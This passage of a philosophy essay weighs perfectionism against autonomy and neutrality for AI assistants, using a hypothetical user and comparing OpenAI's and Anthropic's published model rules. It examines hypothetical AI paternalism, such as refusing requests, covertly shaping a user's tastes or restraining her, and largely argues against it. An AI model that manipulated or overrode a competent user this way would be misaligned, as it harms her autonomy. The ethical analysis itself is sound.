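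The same argument counts against an AI that runs her whole life because she asked it to, since she would stop choosing then too. Mill's case for leaving people alone is a perfectionist one, not a defense of preference satisfaction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that governments may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, partly because he saw individuality as an essential part of a good human life.

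But if individuality is only one part of a good life, it is not obvious why it should always outweigh the others. The encyclopedia gives the example of a law against dangerous drugs that saves many people from ruining their lives and infringes the individuality of only a few. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. It requires an adequate range of good options, but losing a bad option need not deprive people of anything valuable. On this view, an AI could remove a rigged slot machine from Irene's screen without harming her autonomy in any way that matters, as long as she could still choose among choirs, cellos, gardens and good films.

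Raz allowed coercion only to prevent harm, not to make people live well, though unlike Mill he included harm to the person herself. This would protect Irene from compulsory cello lessons, unless missing a great good counts as a kind of harm, as some perfectionists might argue. Joel Feinberg gave people firmer protection by treating autonomy as a sovereign right, which others may not infringe even for the person's overall good. A perfectionist who values autonomy as part of a good life finds it harder to deny that a large enough benefit could outweigh it, but he can say that the benefit would have to be enormous and that hardly anything an AI forced on Irene would qualify.

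Mill also argued, more practically, that the public knows so little about the individual that it will probably interfere wrongly. He considered this the strongest argument against interfering in people's private lives. A powerful AI weakens this argument, because after ten years it may predict better than Irene which hobbies she will still enjoy next spring. But it can't learn from its records whether enjoying a hobby matters more than mastering it, so it could know more about Irene than anyone else and still be wrong about what is good for her.

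### Neutrality between ways of life

Many liberals think that a government should not promote any particular way of living, even if it happens to have found the best one. Mang, in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, sets out the usual argument:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
2. A state must respect each of its citizens when it justifies its use of power to them.
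3. So it may not appeal to any one view of the good life, at least on constitutional essentials and basic matters of justice.
4. Policies that promote good ways of living always appeal to some such view.
5. So the state may not adopt such policies in those matters.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explained why such disagreement can arise without anyone being stupid or selfish. The evidence is complicated, people who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, and people's judgements are shaped by their different experiences. Somebody who prefers a quiet life to one of achievement may have thought about it as carefully as anybody else. Jonathan Quong argued in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that a state can wrong its citizens without coercing them. If it subsidises the arts because they make people's lives better, for example, it presumes that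 some citizens are not fully capable of forming and pursuing their own view of the good.

Perfectionists answer that presuming people make mistakes does not insult them. A government that enforces a disputed law about justice also assumes that its opponents are wrong, and nobody thinks it is treating them as children. They add that respecting a person is different from respecting every opinion she holds, since she can revise her opinions when somebody gives her good reasons. This seems right about an AI that argues openly with Irene, but it does not justify one that changes her mind without giving her reasons.

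Unlike a state, an AI company has no police, and its customers can leave. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes AI systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users, and those users can't vote out the company's leaders. If one assistant recommended the same ideal to a billion people, fewer of them would try other ways of living. Mill thought people learn which lives are good by trying different ones, so the loss of variety could be serious even if the ideal was fairly good.

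A company that has its AI promote only autonomy still faces this objection. An article in Lawfare calls the values Anthropic has chosen for Claude aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because they make the autonomous individual the basic unit of moral concern. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience has thought more about how to live than most engineers have, and she may value independence much less than Mill did.

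Perfectionists also reply that nobody can be neutral in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George Sher's point that every government influences what its citizens want, whether or not it means to. An assistant that only serves preferences also influences what its users want. It can satisfy a wish for a film in a second, while a wish to play in an orchestra takes years and thirty other people. Since people tend to ask again for what worked last time, the assistant will reinforce the wants that are easiest to satisfy.

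This is a good answer to anyone who thinks satisfying preferences is a neutral aim, but it doesn't show that a company may steer people towards its own ideal. Ronald Dworkin, who defended a right to ethical independence, accepted that we can't escape the influence of other people's examples and ideals. He wanted that influence to come from the free choices of millions of people, not from a majority that imposed its decisions on everyone. By the same reasoning, an assistant's makers aren't entitled to choose Irene's tastes just because the assistant is bound to affect them.

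A company can counteract the pull of easy wants without choosing people's goals for them. Once a month, Irene's AI could show her how she spent her time and ask whether she is content with that. The encyclopedia distinguishes policies that help people make their own decisions from policies that encourage particular pursuits, and notes that the first kind may seem less insulting. A monthly review would be the first kind. The AI would still have to choose what to include, though, and a page headed "hours of practice" would give Irene a different impression from one headed "hours of rest".

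### Shared judgements and expert tastes

Moderate perfectionists try to meet the neutrality objection by basing policy on separate judgements that nearly everyone accepts, rather than on a complete doctrine such as Aristotle's or Confucius's. Examples are the judgements that close relationships, aesthetic experience and perseverance contribute to a good life. Moderate perfectionists also use encouragement instead of force, so a town may open a museum but may not make people visit it. Mang adds that the judgements must be sound as well as popular, since a widely shared racist belief would be no basis for policy.

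An AI could work in the same way. It could suggest that Irene ring an old friend without having a theory of human nature, and few people would accuse it of imposing a philosophy. Collis Tahzib objects that someone might reasonably reject any of these judgements, and that it would be very hard to check that all reasonable people accept them. People also tend to stop agreeing when goods compete. Nearly everybody thinks that perseverance and pleasure are both good, but some people would deny that Irene should give up the pleasure of the gloves for the sake of perseverance. An AI could therefore use shared judgements to justify many suggestions, but seldom to justify refusing a request.

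They may also help with the charge of elitism. Nietzsche is associated with the view that only the perfection of great individuals, such as Goethe, counts for anything. A milder view gives everyone's development some value but gives extra weight to the highest achievements, so that improving a prodigy from 99 to 100 counts for more than improving a beginner from 9 to 10. An AI that followed either view would give a gifted teenager its best teaching and leave Irene with her films. But a perfectionist can count equal improvements equally, whoever makes them. A perfectionist can also agree with Spinoza that understanding is not competitive, since one person can have it without depriving another. Copies of an AI tutor could teach Irene and the teenager at the same time, although running more copies would cost more money.

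Elitism about pursuits is harder to avoid. Philosophers' examples of a good life include classical music suspiciously often. Darts, dressmaking and running a children's football league all exercise judgement and perseverance, and a perfectionist who ignores them is probably expressing his own tastes. The people who build AI systems have tastes too, and will find it easier to recognise excellence in chess or programming than in keeping the peace in a quarrelsome family.

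### Goods that a person does not endorse

Ronald Dworkin gave another argument against imposing a good life on people, saying that it can't be done. According to his endorsement constraint, an activity improves someone's life only if she endorses its value. A man who sees no value in prayer, but prays because his neighbours would otherwise punish him, gains nothing from praying. This is stricter than Railton's resonance requirement, because the actual person has to endorse the activity, not just an idealised version of her. The constraint leaves room for objective goods, since it doesn't imply that whatever a person endorses is good for her.

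If Dworkin is right, a perfectionist AI has no reason to push Irene into lessons she thinks are pointless, because her life would be no better even if she learned to play.

Much depends on what counts as endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes citizens who have no opinion about art and visit museums only because the government gives them a tax break. If endorsing an activity means believing that it is valuable, the visits do them no good. But if it is enough that they don't feel alienated from the activity, they may well benefit. The weaker version is more plausible, because people often start an activity for a silly reason and come to value it later. It would allow an AI to encourage someone to try the cello by making the first lesson free.

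Thomas Hurka points out that the constraint is strongest against forcing people to do something and much weaker against removing a bad option. If the AI removes the slot machine, Irene can still choose among worthwhile pursuits and fully endorse the one she chooses. Dworkin replied that living well means responding skilfully to life's challenges, and that other people can't improve a challenge by simplifying it beforehand. This is true of some challenges, such as deciding whether to marry. But hardly anyone thinks Irene would live better if someone put a slot machine in her kitchen for her to resist.

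An AI could also satisfy the constraint by manufacturing the endorsement. After a year of cello music and carefully chosen dinner companions, Irene would sincerely endorse playing. Dworkin held that a change a person endorses doesn't improve her life if the way we secured her endorsement made her less able to reflect on the change's merits. This condition distinguishes the dinners from good teaching. A good cello teacher also changes what Irene values, but she teaches Irene to hear her own faults and judge whether the effort is worth it, so Irene becomes better able to criticise the lessons. The condition would be difficult to test, but it concerns only how the change came about, so people who disagree about the value of playing the cello could still accept it.

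### Consent in advance

Many of these difficulties would disappear if Irene asked the AI to push her. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires to do things from desires about which desires to have and act on. One of his addicts hates his addiction and wants not to act on his craving. Another is glad to be an addict. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Irene may want to watch a film tonight and also wish she were the sort of person who practised. If so, an AI that encourages her to practise is supporting her own preference about which desire to act on.

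Gary Watson asked why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. Irene may have picked up her wish to be disciplined from her mother and never examined it, while her love of old films is entirely her own. People also profess such wishes without much commitment, especially at New Year. So an AI that hears Irene say she wishes she practised more should ask whether she wants its help with this, and not treat the remark as an instruction. Frankfurt's distinction doesn't justify strengthening someone who is content with her desires, and desire theorists and perfectionists disagree most about such people.

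Someone who does want help can bind herself in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. They were right to keep him tied up, because the song had overpowered his judgement, untying him would have killed him, and the danger was over once they had rowed past.

Parfit described a very different case, in which a young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit a large estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will grow selfish, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, because he has changed his mind and not because a song has overpowered him. It is hard to say what his wife should do, but she can't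 treat him as a man who isn't himself.

When Irene asks on Monday to be kept at her cello practice whatever she says later, and on Thursday asks for the afternoon off, the AI has to work out why she is asking. If she is only tired, she is a little like Ulysses. If she has discovered that she dislikes the cello, she is more like the Russian. The AI should give a lot of weight to a new reason, such as a sore wrist, and to anything she said on Monday about which excuses to ignore.

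When the AI can't tell whether someone is tired or has really changed their mind, it can wait. Suppose ten people make Irene's request on Thursday, and eight are only tired while two have really changed their minds. An AI that always gives in fails the eight, and one that never gives in fails the two, perhaps for years. If it promises to drop the matter on Sunday for anyone who still wants that, the two lose only three days, and most of the eight will probably have started practising again by then.

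How the AI keeps her to her word also matters. If it refuses to supply the gloves, as she asked it to, she can still put the cello away. But if it locks her in the music room, it restrains a competent adult who is telling it to stop. Some people with bipolar disorder sign statements asking doctors to treat them in a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time, but those statements are meant for periods when the person can't judge well, and Irene can judge well when she asks to stop. An earlier promise can justify the AI in nagging her or refusing to help her quit, but not in taking away her ability to call the arrangement off.

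Advance consent also has to be specific. A user who accepted forty pages of terms that mentioned "well-being features" has not agreed to evening stories chosen to change her tastes.

### What two companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on these questions. The October 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Anthropic's January 2026 *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement and gives reasons for most of its instructions. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

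| What the AI might do for Irene's good | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Argue with her | May push back politely, but respects her final decision | May voice concern, but respects her right to decide about her own life |
| Act without being asked | Must stay within the scope she agreed to, even if going further seems best for her | Holds actions she didn't ask for to a higher standard than ones she did |
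| Give her less help than it could | Refuses only when instructions of higher authority require it | Must be open about not helping fully |
| Influence her unseen | Forbids the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy | Forbids deception and any influence that bypasses her reasoning |
| Hold her to an earlier request | Her later request replaces the earlier one | Her later request usually takes precedence, but not always |

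OpenAI's rules come closest to a preference theory. They describe the assistant as a tool for empowering people, and OpenAI lets users override as many of its instructions as it can, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the model should assume that a user has a "weak preference towards self-actualization", and also towards kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This is an assumption about what people want, so it no longer applies if a user says that she has no interest in self-actualization. A perfectionist would instead tell the model that developing their abilities is good for people whether or not they want to.

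OpenAI describes a model that withholds help for the sake of learning. A developer has set it up as a mathematics tutor and told it to give hints, not solutions. When a student of about fourteen tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve a problem, OpenAI says it should keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The same rule lets a developer stop a recipe app from discussing sport, so the example doesn't commit OpenAI to any view about the value of learning.

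The ranking makes it hard for users to hold themselves to an earlier decision. Irene's requests on Monday and Thursday have equal authority, so the model follows the later one. She could choose a practice app whose developer has told the model to be firm, which is roughly what people do when they hire a strict teacher. She could also write the developer's instructions herself, but then she could rewrite them on Thursday.

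OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this deference that resembles the argument for state neutrality. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate, more protective principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Mill made a similar exception for children.

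Anthropic goes further towards an objective account. It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. To judge what is good for people without imposing its own ideas, Claude is to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom. People generally regard flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care.

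This is close to moderate perfectionism because it relies on a few widely shared judgements rather than a theory of human nature. The test of reflective endorsement comes from the informed-preference tradition. Together, the two resemble a hybrid theory, but they could conflict. If Irene thinks hard about a life of films and endorses it, her reliance on the AI passes the test, though many people would doubt that she is flourishing. Anthropic's respect for people's decisions about their own lives suggests that Claude should tell her its doubts and then find her a film.

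Anthropic's rules are easier to apply to the nursing student at nineteen than at forty. Enrolling on a course usually shows that a student wants to learn, so Claude would have good reason to explain heart failure to her as well as help with the essay. By forty, she may endorse the earpiece on reflection only because twenty years with the assistant have shaped her judgement, and a test based on her endorsement can't correct for that.

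Anthropic shows some awareness of this. It notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and it wants Claude to foster independent thinking. It also wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because doing so is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. OpenAI similarly says it intends to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But someone has to decide which of Irene's hours with the AI are beneficial. If she says she enjoys all of them, a company that calls some of them wasted needs a view about what is good for her.
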